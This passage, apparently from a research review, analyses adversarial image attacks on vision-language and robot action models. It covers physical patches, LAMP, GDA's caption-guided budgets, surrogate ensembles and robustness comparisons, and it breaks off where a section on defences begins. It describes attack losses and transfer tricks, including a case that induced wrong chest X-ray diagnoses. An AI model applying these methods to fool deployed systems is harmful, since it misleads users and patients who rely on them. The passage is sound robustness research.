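A patch on a wall or a piece of clothing looks different in every photograph, so it has to work despite changes in light, distance and angle. Liu, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, simulated these changes while training their patches. At each step they changed the brightness and colour, rotated the patch by up to 30 degrees, resized it by up to 15%, bent it slightly and shifted the background. They too used only the model's replies, with 10,000 queries.

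They also made the patch less conspicuous by starting from a picture of a real object, such as a dog, and limiting the added noise to 16/255. Two more loss terms also kept the patch similar to its surroundings, one by comparing pixel values and the other by comparing the patterns of coarse and fine detail.

Liu, Chen and Hu printed the patches and took 100 photographs of scenes that contained them. The target reply was "I don't know", and the four victim models gave exactly that reply between 71.5% and 75.7% of the time, averaged over three tasks. With patches inserted digitally into COCO pictures, the rates were between 84.7% and 87.5%, so printing and photographing the patches lowered the rate by roughly 12 to 14 percentage points. The models were LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, all from 2023 or earlier.

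Like *Pandora's Box*, the attack is formally targeted, although in practice it mostly disables the model.

### Two altered pictures among several

Many models accept several pictures in one prompt. An attacker who posts pictures on a web page may control only some of those in a prompt and can't choose their order. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) computed universal perturbations for this setting on Mantis-CLIP, with a budget of 12/255, and tested them unchanged on other models.

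Three parts of their loss make the correct answer less likely and push the language model's hidden states and attention away from their clean values. A fourth part, the "contagious" loss, makes the tokens of clean pictures attend more to the tokens of altered ones, so the damage spreads. A fifth weakens the link between a picture and its number in the prompt, such as "image 2", so the perturbation works in any position.

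The attack worked best when it perturbed the first two pictures in the prompt, and slightly less well when it perturbed the last two. This makes sense because a token in these language models can attend only to earlier tokens, so a perturbed picture can affect only the clean pictures after it.

LAMP's success rate averaged 75.8% over seven models and five benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attack. The contagious loss explains only a small part of this lead. Leaving out one of the five parts of the loss lowered the success rate by about 2 or 3 percentage points, and leaving out two lowered it by about 4 to 11.

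The success rates are probably too high. Ishmam and colleagues computed the perturbations on Mantis-CLIP, where the average rate was 71.9%, yet the rates were higher on two models not used in the computation, LLaVA-v1.6 (78.9%) and Qwen-VL-Chat (79.9%). Perturbations are normally less effective on other models. Most likely, the success rate includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, and some of the attacked models are worse than Mantis at handling several images. The earlier attacks in the comparison also had higher rates on those models. LAMP's lead of 15 to 23 percentage points on each model is therefore more informative than its rates.

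### Two conditions for reaching another model

According to Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA), a perturbation has to meet two conditions to transfer from a surrogate encoder to a victim model. It must alter the output of the victim's encoder, which may have a different patch size or different training data. The damage must then survive the connector and the language model and change the reply. The overall success rate is the product of two rates:

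$$P(\text{wrong reply}) = P(\text{encoder damaged}) \times P(\text{wrong reply} \mid \text{encoder damaged}),$$

if one ignores replies that are wrong for other reasons. For example, if a perturbation damages the victim's encoder on 60% of pictures and half of that damage reaches the reply, the attack succeeds 30% of the time.

The perturbations that Kim and colleagues moved between models with the same encoder met the first condition automatically, so their results concern only the second. Success on unfamiliar encoders doesn't guarantee wrong replies. In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn an attacker's written instruction into a perturbation. For untargeted attacks, the perturbation doesn't depend on the picture, so it is universal. On four CLIP encoders that were not among the surrogates, it caused misclassification 76.5% of the time on average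 and caption retrieval errors 62.9% of the time. Against models that wrote captions, it succeeded only 19.3% of the time on COCO and 19.0% on Flickr30k. X-Transfer, an earlier universal attack, showed a similar drop, from 76.5% to 21.0% and 18.5%.

A small shift in the encoder's summary vector can change a class label. A caption, however, depends on many patches, and a language model can write an acceptable one even if some of those patches are damaged. The perturbation may also have affected the captioning models' encoders less, so the second condition may not explain the whole drop.

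### Where the models look

To look for the cause of poor transfer, Zhang and colleagues compared the parts of the picture that each model relies on. They took attention maps from two CLIP encoders, from SigLIP (another encoder trained on image-text pairs) and from LLaVA while it generated text. For each pair of maps, they compared the most important 20% of patches. They measured overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

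They also used a method called Grad-ECLIP to make a map that depends on a caption. Grad-ECLIP scores each patch by how much CLIP's summary vector attends to it and how much the patch's value vector raises the similarity between the picture and the caption. Zhang and colleagues call high-scoring regions "grounded" in the text. With the caption "a dog catches a red frisbee", the dog and the frisbee should score high and the lawn low.

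| Maps compared | Overlap of the top 20% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and the caption-based map | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| LLaVA and the caption-based map | 0.223 | 0.325 |

Two random selections of 20% of the patches would have an overlap of 0.111, because they would share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%. LLaVA's attention therefore agrees with that of either CLIP encoder no better than chance. At the highest overlap, 0.223, the two maps share about 36% of their top patches, compared with 20% by chance.

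VT-Attack also did little to target the regions that matter to the caption. It reached only 41% of the most caption-relevant fifth of the patches, and how strongly it disturbed a patch was almost uncorrelated with that patch's relevance (0.05). Zhang and colleagues found that it often concentrated on the background, or disturbed a few patches of a dog while leaving most of the animal intact. In a separate test, hiding the patches that the caption-based map ranked highest removed more of the caption's key words than hiding the same share of patches at random.

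This is good evidence that caption-relevant regions are worth attacking, but differences in attention can't be the main reason for poor transfer. LLaVA's attention map overlaps equally little with the maps of both CLIP encoders, yet GDA succeeds against LLaVA 55.4% of the time when computed on ViT-L/14 and only 36.6% when computed on ViT-B/16. LLaVA's own encoder is a version of ViT-L/14, so having a similar encoder evidently matters more than attending to the same regions.

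### How GDA concentrates the damage

GDA changes where the perturbation may be strong and what it tries to disrupt. The attacker first has a captioning model describe the picture in a short sentence and computes the caption-based relevance map $M$. A pixel at position $(i,j)$ then receives its own budget,

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = r\,\varepsilon + (1 - r)\,\varepsilon\,\frac{M_{ij}}{\bar M},$$

where $\bar M$ is the average relevance and $r$ is the share of the budget that all pixels receive equally. The average over the picture remains $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $r = 0.2$, a pixel with no relevance to the caption may change by at most 1.6/255, while highly relevant ones may change by much more than 8/255.

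The loss has three parts. Two act globally: one lowers the similarity between the whole picture and its caption, and the other moves all the visual tokens away from their clean values. The third works phrase by phrase. A program extracts the noun phrases from the caption, such as "a dog" and "a red frisbee", and Grad-ECLIP finds the set of patches $R_n$ that belongs to each phrase $n$. With $c_n$ as the average clean token of those patches, GDA maximises

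$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|R_n|}\sum_{i \in R_n}\big[1 - \cos(v'_i,\, c_n)\big].$$

VT-Attack's relation loss also pushes tokens away from the centre of their group, but it groups tokens by their similarity to one another, while GDA groups them by what the caption mentions. GDA's three losses closely resemble VT-Attack's, and the two attacks differ most clearly in GDA's uneven budget.

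The method doesn't need a very good caption. When BLIP-2 wrote the captions instead of GPT-4o, the success rate on LLaVA fell only from 55.4% to 55.3%. Adding verbs to the noun phrases lowered the rate slightly, to 54.3%, probably because an action, such as a dog catching a frisbee, has no image patches beyond those of the dog and the frisbee.

### What GDA gains on open models

Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14 with an average budget of 8/255. The table gives the share of captions for Flickr30k pictures that a model judge rejected after each part of GDA was added.

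| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the clean image only | 39.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| With mismatch between image and caption | 44.2% | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| With noun phrases | 48.8% | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| With uneven budget (full GDA) | 55.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |
| VT-Attack | 46.0% | 31.4% | 31.6% |

GDA beat VT-Attack by 8 to 10 points on each model, mostly because of the uneven budget. The noun phrases helped on LLaVA and InternVL3, but their 1.2-point gain on Qwen2.5-VL may be chance. Zhang and colleagues give $r = 0.2$ as their default, although the full GDA rates match those they list for $r = 0.4$. The discrepancy hardly matters, because results for the two settings differ by at most 1.2 points.

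An uneven budget could make the perturbation easier to see where it is strongest. GDA's images scored 0.916 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and VT-Attack's scored 0.898, so GDA's were slightly closer to the originals on this measure. But the score is an average over the whole image and may not reflect a visible disturbance on one face or object.

All of the success rates include some false alarms, so they overstate the attacks' effects. One of the weaker attacks, adapted from a technique for image classifiers, left the average similarity between LLaVA's captions and the clean pictures almost unchanged (0.3153, compared with 0.3151 without an attack), yet the judge still rejected 17.6% of the captions. If the judge would also reject about 17.6% of captions for clean pictures, GDA spoiled at least 46% of LLaVA's acceptable captions and VT-Attack at least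 34%. GDA still leads after this correction.

The choice of surrogate had a larger effect than the choice of attack. Against LLaVA, GDA's rate fell from 55.4% with ViT-L/14 to 36.6% with ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2. The last figure is barely above the rate of the attack that left the captions' average similarity unchanged. VT-Attack reached 28.4% with both ViT-B/16 and SigLIP, but the ViT-B/16 figure is doubtful because its row of results matches another attack's to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

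Results for the remaining open models vary widely. On OpenFlamingo, GDA only matched VT-Attack, which succeeded almost every time. GDA's success rate was 38.6% on BLIP-2 and 33.2% on Kimi-VL, compared with 27.6% and 28.2% for VT-Attack. An end-to-end attack computed on BLIP-2 reached 84.4% on that model, but only 23% to 28% on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL. With access to the whole model, the end-to-end attack was therefore far stronger than GDA on BLIP-2, but it transferred poorly to other models.

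GDA's lead was smaller on other tasks. When the models had to name the object in small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset, their average error rate was 17.5% on clean pictures, 57.4% after VT-Attack and 60.7% after GDA.

On TextVQA, weak and strong attacks did nearly equal damage. Kimi-VL's error rate rose from 8.0% to between 51.0% and 56.2% under every attack, including those that barely affected its captions. The main cause may be resizing rather than the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues optimise each picture at the surrogate's input resolution, and shrinking a picture to the small size that CLIP takes can make its text unreadable. Testing Kimi-VL on clean pictures resized in the same way would show how much of the error comes from the perturbation.

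### Several surrogates and varied inputs

Against commercial models, whose encoders are unknown, Zhang and colleagues added two general techniques to every attack. They computed each perturbation on three CLIP encoders at once (ViT-L/14, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32) and varied the image during optimisation (random resizing is a common way to do this). The table gives success rates on captions, with GDA's rates without these techniques for comparison.

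| Model | VT-Attack with additions | GDA with additions | GDA without additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.3% | 80.0% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.5% | 66.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 81.7% | – |

These rates can't be ranked against those for open models, because the attacks on open models used one surrogate and no varied inputs. GPT-4o's rate was 80.0%, but it was only 16.6% in the plain setting used for open models, where InternVL3's was 41.2%. The judge might reject about 16.6% of captions without any attack, so plain GDA may have had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Doubling the budget to 16/255 raised plain GDA's rates on GPT-4o and Gemini to only about 20% at most.

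The additions therefore account for most of the success on commercial models. Even VT-Attack with the additions did far better than GDA without them. GDA's own contribution is its lead of 8 to 18 points over VT-Attack in the same setting.

Using several surrogates helps because it cancels out some of what is peculiar to each one. As a simplified model, suppose that every encoder's gradient is the sum of a part that all encoders share and a part of its own, and that the individual parts are unrelated to one another. If the shared part makes up a fraction $s$ of the gradient's squared length, the cosine between the average gradient of $K$ surrogates and the victim's gradient is

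$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s + (1-s)/K}}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.10 and three give 0.16. An unlimited number would give 0.32, because surrogates cannot supply the victim's individual part. For small steps of equal length, the rise in the victim's loss is proportional to the cosine, so three surrogates would raise it about 58% faster than one.

The surrogates also have to differ from one another. Three CLIP encoders probably share some features that a commercial model's encoder lacks, and averaging over the three doesn't remove these. Sun and colleagues drew their surrogates from a large pool of CLIP models with different architectures and training data, and gave each processor a different one during training. This should cancel more of the features specific to individual models, although those common to all CLIP models remain.

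Varying the input makes a perturbation less dependent on the surrogate's patch boundaries. A perturbation computed on one fixed image can exploit their exact positions, but the victim may resize the picture and cut it into patches of another size, which puts the same pixels in different patches. If the attacker resizes the picture differently at each step, only a perturbation that works at many sizes keeps raising the loss. SGA uses copies at five scales for the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues introduced both techniques together on the commercial models, so the results don't show which one contributed more.

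A rejected caption can still be partly right, and this was probably true of many captions from the three attacked commercial models. Measured with RN-50, an encoder that was not among the surrogates, these models' captions had average similarities between 0.194 and 0.217. The open models' captions for clean pictures scored between 0.240 and 0.260, and OpenFlamingo's captions, almost all of which were rejected, scored 0.126.

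Zhang and colleagues also tested GDA on 100 chest X-rays, split evenly among four diagnoses. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong diagnosis for 61% of the attacked images. In their example, its diagnosis changed from lung opacity to COVID-19, with high confidence both times and a description of findings to match. The 61% is hard to interpret because they report no error rate for the clean X-rays, and random guessing among the four diagnoses would be wrong 75% of the time.

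## Which models hold up, and why

GDA's success rates came from different settings for open and commercial models, so they can't be used to rank the models. MABA's tests are better for this because Li, Yang and colleagues gave every model the same 1,000 COCO photographs. They altered the photographs using a single surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. None of the victim models uses that encoder.

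### Seven open models on one test

The table gives GPTScore (0 to 100) for captions and accuracy on VQAv2 questions. The "lost" columns give the drop as a share of the clean score.

| Model | GPTScore, clean | GPTScore, attacked | Lost | VQA, clean | VQA, attacked | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 77.26 | 56.14 | 27.3% | 57.94 | 40.40 | 30.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.97 | 43.02 | 47.5% | 81.47 | 60.22 | 26.1% |
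| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.56 | 29.85 | 62.5% | 80.19 | 54.89 | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.94 | 26.69 | 63.9% | 76.12 | 52.38 | 31.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.82 | 27.17 | 66.0% | 79.54 | 54.17 | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.47 | 26.88 | 66.6% | 81.04 | 52.37 | 35.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 63.65 | 16.39 | 74.2% | 47.98 | 31.28 | 34.8% |

The "lost" columns average 58.3% and 31.6%, which confirms that the paper's headline drops are relative. The models rank differently when the losses are measured in points. On questions, MiniGPT-4 lost the fewest points of any model (16.7) but the second-largest share of its accuracy.

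BLIP-2's row combines results from two versions of the model. Li, Yang and colleagues used a version fine-tuned on COCO captions for the captioning test and the ordinary pretrained version for the questions. The fine-tuned version held up best at captioning. After the attack, 14% of its captions fell into the lowest GPTScore band, compared with 31% for LLaVA-OneVision, 47% to 54% for the next four models and 69% for MiniGPT-4.

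The rest of the ranking depends largely on the attack. BLIP-2 also lost the smallest share of its GPTScore under the study's three targeted attacks, and LLaVA-OneVision was always among the best three. But InternVL3 had the second-smallest loss under AttackVLM (13.7%) and the largest under FOA (46.1%). MiniGPT-4, the weakest model under MABA, came second under FOA. The ranking also depends on the measure. By CIDEr, which compares wording, MiniCPM-o was the second most robust model under MABA, and LLaVA-OneVision did no better than MiniGPT-4.

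The prompts also differed. Li, Yang and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4 to describe each image in detail, gave BLIP-2 the opening words "a photo of", and asked the other five for one short sentence. A long description can contain more errors, which may explain part of MiniGPT-4's poor result.

### Yes/no, number and other questions

Averaged over the seven models, the attack affected the three types of question very differently.

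| Answer type | Clean | Attacked | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 82.74% | 68.73% | 16.9% |
| Number | 58.33% | 35.05% | 39.9% |
| Other | 67.07% | 37.60% | 43.9% |

Much of the apparent robustness on yes/no questions probably comes from correct guesses. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute the losses on number questions to the fine detail that counting requires. Guessing also helps on these questions, because small numbers are common answers, so the attack may have damaged the models' ability to count more than the 39.9% figure indicates.

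VQAv2 also sorts questions into 65 types by their opening words. Li, Yang and colleagues report that the attack pushed accuracy below 50% on an average of 32 of these types per model. InternVL3 raised that average considerably, falling below 50% on 53 types, while the other four models in this analysis did so on 23 to 28. Yet InternVL3's overall accuracy under attack was 54.17%, almost the same as MiniCPM-o's. Either InternVL3 did well on a few very common types, or one of the counts is wrong.

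### Commercial models

MABA also lowered the scores of three commercial models.

| Model | GPTScore, clean | GPTScore, attacked | Lost | VQA, clean | VQA, attacked | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 81.29 | 43.99 | 45.9% | 72.41 | 61.38 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 84.49 | 42.13 | 50.1% | 80.88 | 62.23 | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.95 | 39.11 | 54.0% | 79.71 | 57.90 | 27.4% |

The attacks degraded the commercial models less than most of the open ones, but about as much as LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with only about 7 billion parameters. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that commercial models align images and text in more complex ways, which a simple surrogate model imitates poorly. Larger encoders, or the resizing or compression of uploaded images, could explain the difference equally well.

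Claude 4.5 lost the smallest share of its clean score on both tasks. On questions, this is partly because its clean score was lower, and GPT-5 was still slightly more accurate under attack. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests a targeted attack, also reports that Claude 4.5 was the most robust of the closed models. In its comparison tests, FOA succeeded on 22.8% of images against GPT-5 and 58.4% against Gemini 2.5, so GPT-5 was more robust than Gemini 2.5, as it was under MABA.

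All three models now have successors, and the evidence on them is patchy. According to its model judge, GDA spoiled most of GPT-5.4's captions when it used several surrogates. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) presents targeted attacks on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web interfaces. In one example, all three described a picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. Selected examples like this show that the attack can work on newer models, but not how often it succeeds or whether these models are more robust than the ones MABA tested.

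Liu and Lao report that their attack failed when they uploaded their most successful image, the altered screenshot of computer code, to GPT-4o. Its reply mentioned distortion in the picture, transcribed the code correctly and did not include the attacker's web address. They made only this one test and did not keep the transcript. Still, a model that flags the damage to the user is safer than one that misreads the picture without warning.

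### Does a larger model help?

Li, Yang and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families. When the encoder stayed the same, a larger language model made little difference. Qwen2.5-VL-72B captioned attacked images about as badly as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, although its language model is more than 20 times the size. This makes sense because both language models receive similar damaged tokens.

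The comparison used only captions, where a language model's general knowledge helps least. A larger language model might help more with questions it can partly answer from their wording. Still, the result is consistent with an earlier study of white-box attacks, in which Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2024) found that neither a larger language model nor a higher input resolution made open models more robust, as reported in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025).

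Encoder size looks like a more promising explanation. The InternVL3 models from 1B to 14B have an encoder with 304 million parameters, while the 38B and 78B models have one with 6 billion. The two larger models held up better. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these models also have larger language models, but language-model size had made little difference elsewhere.

The encoders also differ in how close they are in size to the surrogate, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14, has about 300 million parameters, which is closer to the smaller InternVL3 encoder than to the 6-billion-parameter one. The larger encoder may resemble the surrogate less, in which case a perturbation computed on a larger surrogate, or on the encoder itself, might do just as much damage. Neither test appears in the study.

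Comparisons between model families give little evidence that encoder size explains robustness. LLaVA-OneVision, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o all started from the same encoder, SigLIP-SO400M, but lost 47.5%, 63.9% and 62.5% of their caption scores, respectively. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder is about 50% larger, yet it lost more than any of them. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, the most and least robust models at captioning, use versions of the same billion-parameter encoder.

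Li, Yang and colleagues also attribute MiniGPT-4's weakness to its encoder, EVA-G, which differs from the surrogate mainly in depth. But BLIP-2 uses the same encoder and was not similarly weak, which suggests that the encoder is not the main reason, unless fine-tuning changed BLIP-2's copy a great deal.

### Trained modules and specialist training

Li, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 to how much of each model its developers trained. MiniGPT-4's developers trained only a linear layer in the connector, while the developers of the fine-tuned BLIP-2 trained the encoder and the whole connector. To test this explanation, the researchers compared pretrained versions of BLIP-2, in which only the connector was trained, with fine-tuned versions, using three different language models. The fine-tuned version was more robust to attack with all three, and slightly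 better on clean images. InstructBLIP, whose developers trained the full connector, also did better than MiniGPT-4.

Training more modules can't fully explain why some models hold up better. LLaVA-OneVision, Phi-4-Multimodal, Qwen2.5-VL, MiniCPM-o and InternVL3 had all three of their parts trained, but each lost a much larger share of its caption scores than BLIP-2 did.

Fine-tuning also trained BLIP-2 specifically to caption COCO photographs, which is the task used in the test. Li, Yang and colleagues treat this as a separate explanation, arguing that specialists are robust at their own task and that models lose robustness as they acquire more abilities. But the same fine-tuning run both unfroze the encoder and made BLIP-2 a specialist, so the comparison can't distinguish the two causes. Fine-tuning BLIP-2 on COCO captions with the encoder frozen would separate them.

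The measures in this comparison also favour a specialist, because they give higher scores for the typical wording of COCO captions even when the model extracts little information from the picture. But wording alone can't explain BLIP-2's result, because BLIP-2 also had the highest GPTScore of the seven models under attack.

The other evidence that specialized models hold up better comes from LLaVA-OneVision. Li, Yang and colleagues describe it as concentrating on single images, unlike models that also learned from video and from several images at once. But their review of earlier work lists it among the models whose developers added such data, so it is unclear why LLaVA-OneVision is one of the more robust open models.

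Training the encoder on attacked images was the only intervention with a large and consistent effect. It protected two versions of LLaVA but lowered their scores on clean images.

### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

Fox and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision using untargeted PGD with full access to both models, so the results don't depend on how closely either model resembles a surrogate. LLaVA converts the visual tokens and places them among the words, whereas Llama brings in information from the image through an extra attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. Llama's encoder is also larger, and Meta trained the model on billions of image-text pairs.

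The table gives the loss of accuracy on 500 questions from VQAv2, in points and as a share of the clean accuracy.

| Budget | LLaVA: points | LLaVA: share | Llama: points | Llama: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7.0 | 8.0% | 6.6 | 15.4% |
| 8/255 | 8.4 | 9.6% | 9.8 | 22.9% |
| 16/255 | 10.6 | 12.1% | 6.6 | 15.4% |
| 128/255 | 20.0 | 22.9% | 5.4 | 12.6% |
| 255/255 | 36.0 | 41.2% | 10.2 | 24.5% |

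Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more robust model, particularly under large perturbations, and suggest that its attention layers and larger training set may be responsible. But Llama lost the larger share of its accuracy at the smaller perturbation budgets, which are the relevant ones for an attack that a person shouldn't notice.

The clean scores are a more serious problem. Llama answered only 42.8% of the questions correctly, although Meta reports 75.2% on VQAv2. Fox and colleagues suspect that their prompts or image processing didn't suit the model. If so, Llama may have been answering many questions without properly using the picture, and an attack on the picture could then do little further harm. The scoring was also generous. An answer counted as correct if it contained any of the human answers or formed part of one, so "no" would be accepted where a person had written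 "snow".

The attack was probably weak. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any image, yet LLaVA still scored 51.4%. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 36.2% when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. An effective attack can't do less damage with a larger budget, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. However, a three-point change could be chance in a sample of this size. On VQAv2, Mei and colleagues' end-to-end attack did far more damage to a smaller model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing about two-thirds of its accuracy.

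Fox and colleagues used between 5 and 30 steps. Their update rule also computes the loss from only the image and the prompt, without the correct answer. If they implemented it that way, the attack may not have been pushing the model away from the correct answer. The study confirms that both models are vulnerable, but it is poor evidence about which design is better.

A single model's robustness can also depend on the perturbation budget. In the targeted attacks of Zini and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted small perturbations well but became much more vulnerable as the budget grew, which a test at one budget would have missed.

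### The conflict over BLIP-2

BLIP-2 appears in several studies, with results that seem incompatible.

| Test | Version of BLIP-2 | Source of the perturbation | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lao | Pretrained, OPT-2.7B | Several models, then a noise-generating network | 16/255 | No change in 2,205 replies |
| MABA, captions | Fine-tuned, OPT-6.7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 16/255 | GPTScore from 77.26 to 56.14 |
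| MABA, questions | Pretrained, OPT-6.7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 16/255 | Accuracy from 57.94% to 40.40% |
| VT-Attack | BLIP-2 | Its own encoder | 8/255 | CLIP score from 30.44 to 20.32 |

Liu and Lao's result is the most surprising, because BLIP-2 was one of the surrogates in all three of their groups. They offer three explanations, and think the most likely is that the network that generates the noise removes whatever would have affected BLIP-2. The second is that BLIP-2 loses the perturbation when it shrinks each picture from 448 to 224 pixels a side and its Q-Former then passes on only 32 vectors. The third is that BLIP-2 contributed little to the combined gradient during optimisation, so the other models mostly determined the attack.

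Elsewhere in the paper, they treat the Q-Former as the established cause and suggest that such a bottleneck could serve as a defence that needs little compute. VT-Attack is strong evidence against this. Wang and colleagues computed their perturbation on BLIP-2's own encoder with half the budget, and it still ruined the captions after passing through the Q-Former. Random noise lowered the CLIP score only to 30.29. The score for InstructBLIP, which also has a Q-Former, fell from 31.07 to 20.47. MABA's results on questions are also evidence against it, since the pretrained BLIP-2 lost 30% of its accuracy even when the perturbation was computed on a different encoder.

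Shrinking the image is a more plausible obstacle, but it probably wouldn't block the noise completely. Each new pixel is roughly the average of four old ones. If the four changes were independent and each was either +16/255 or −16/255, their average would typically be about 8/255 in size, which is as large as VT-Attack's whole budget. However, the averaging might destroy the pattern that made the noise effective.

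BLIP-2 may also have held up simply because it gave an empty or fixed reply whatever the picture showed. Its replies didn't change by a single word in 2,205 comparisons, while the wording of almost all the other three models' replies changed. Even harmless noise of this size would normally change the wording now and then. Pretrained versions of BLIP-2 expect a prompt in the form "Question: … Answer:", which Li, Yang and colleagues used, and may return an empty or fixed reply to a bare instruction such as "Describe this image". The published replies would make this easy to check.

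The 2,205 comparisons also have limited variety because they come from only 147 attacked pictures, made from seven originals. To test directly whether the network was the obstacle, Liu and Lao propose giving BLIP-2 the optimised image before the network converts it into noise and seeing whether the replies change. They did not run this test.

None of this makes BLIP-2 robust. A transfer test measures the damage $D$ from one particular perturbation, while robustness depends on the worst perturbation within the budget:

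$$D(\delta_{\text{surrogate}}) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D(\delta).$$

The value on the left can be small even when the one on the right is very large. BLIP-2, for example, completely resisted one transferred perturbation but failed badly when the attacker used BLIP-2's own encoder. The same caution applies to every ranking based on MABA, including that of the commercial models. Resistance to transfer is still useful to a company that keeps its weights secret, because outside attackers then have to rely on surrogates or queries.

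A stronger attack can weaken even that protection, with no change to the model. On what appears to be the same captioning test, SGA left BLIP with a CIDEr score of 91.4, while the June 2026 attack by Yu and colleagues left it with 56.3. Their attack estimates which part of the gradient is specific to the surrogate by attacking an almost meaningless image, the average of the whole dataset plus a little noise. It then subtracts most of that part.

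### Models that act

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movement. Errors can accumulate because the robot has to get many movements right in a row. For example, if each of 200 steps had an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, the robot would finish only about 13% of the time. But real robots can sometimes correct a mistake when they see the scene again.

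Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, tested OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Their set of attacks, VLA-Fool, includes one that aims directly at modality misalignment by changing both the image and the instruction. With $p_i$ as the vector of image patch $i$, $w_j$ as the vector of word $j$, and primes for the altered inputs, it maximises

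$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w'_j)\big|.$$

In a clean scene, the patches that show the bowl should match the word "bowl" better than the patches that show the table do. The attack is meant to change this whole pattern of matches, but its loss rewards any change, including harmless ones. If every similarity fell by 0.1, the loss would be 0.1, but the bowl patches would still match "bowl" best.

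The table compares the average failure rates for several attacks.

| Attack | Tasks failed |
|---|---|
| Patch on the robot's arm | 100% |
| Cross-modal misalignment | 95.6% to 100% |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 84.9% |
| Optimised changes to the instruction | 79.2% |
| Patch on an object in the scene | 75.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.5% |

The misalignment attack caused failure in 97.6% of attempts on tasks that depend on spatial relations, 95.6% on tasks about identifying objects, 96.7% on tasks with a set goal and 100% on long tasks with several stages. Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking the match between image and words is sufficient and necessary to make the robot fail. Their results contradict the claim that it is necessary, because the patch on the arm caused failure every time even though its loss didn't include the match.

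The first half is uncertain too. The results for the misalignment attack form a grid with the four task groups along both sides and an empty diagonal. This suggests that the researchers combined scenes from one group with instructions from another. If they did, many of the tasks may have been impossible, since a robot can't pick up a bowl that isn't in the scene. The high failure rates would then be weak evidence about the effect of small perturbations.

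Yan and colleagues also give no failure rate for unaltered inputs, so we can't tell how many of the failures under Gaussian noise were due to the noise. They mention that the model completes fewer of the tasks outside the spatial group even on unaltered inputs, and they stopped each attempt after 200 steps, which may be too few for the long tasks. The noise was also strong. If its stated standard deviation of 30 is on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a typical change was nearly twice MABA's maximum.

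Attacks on navigation had more moderate success. *AdvNav* (2026) attacked HAMT, which follows written directions through a building, and succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. It used only the model's behaviour to adjust the perturbation, a smooth change in brightness similar to haze or dust on the lens. Such a change could occur naturally, but it doesn't fit the small per-pixel budgets used elsewhere.

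There is far less evidence for video and audio. MABA's tests used only still photographs, although several of the models it attacked also accept video and MiniCPM-o accepts sound. LAMP's attack on prompts with several pictures suggests that damage could spread from some frames of a video to others, but neighbouring frames resemble each other much more than separate pictures do, so a clean frame might also help the model correct a damaged one. The audio attacks in *SoundBreak* can't extend MABA's ranking, because a limit on changes to a sound wave has no equivalent in pixel values.

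## Defences and what they cost

A defence can change the model before deployment, or it can act at test time on each image as it arrives. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides test-time defences by whether they adjust any of the model's parameters. Training the vision encoder on attacked images has the best evidence behind it.

### Training the encoder on attacked images

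In adversarial training, the developer computes an attack on each training image and trains the model to give the right output anyway. Doing this for a whole vision-language model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers train only the image encoder this way.

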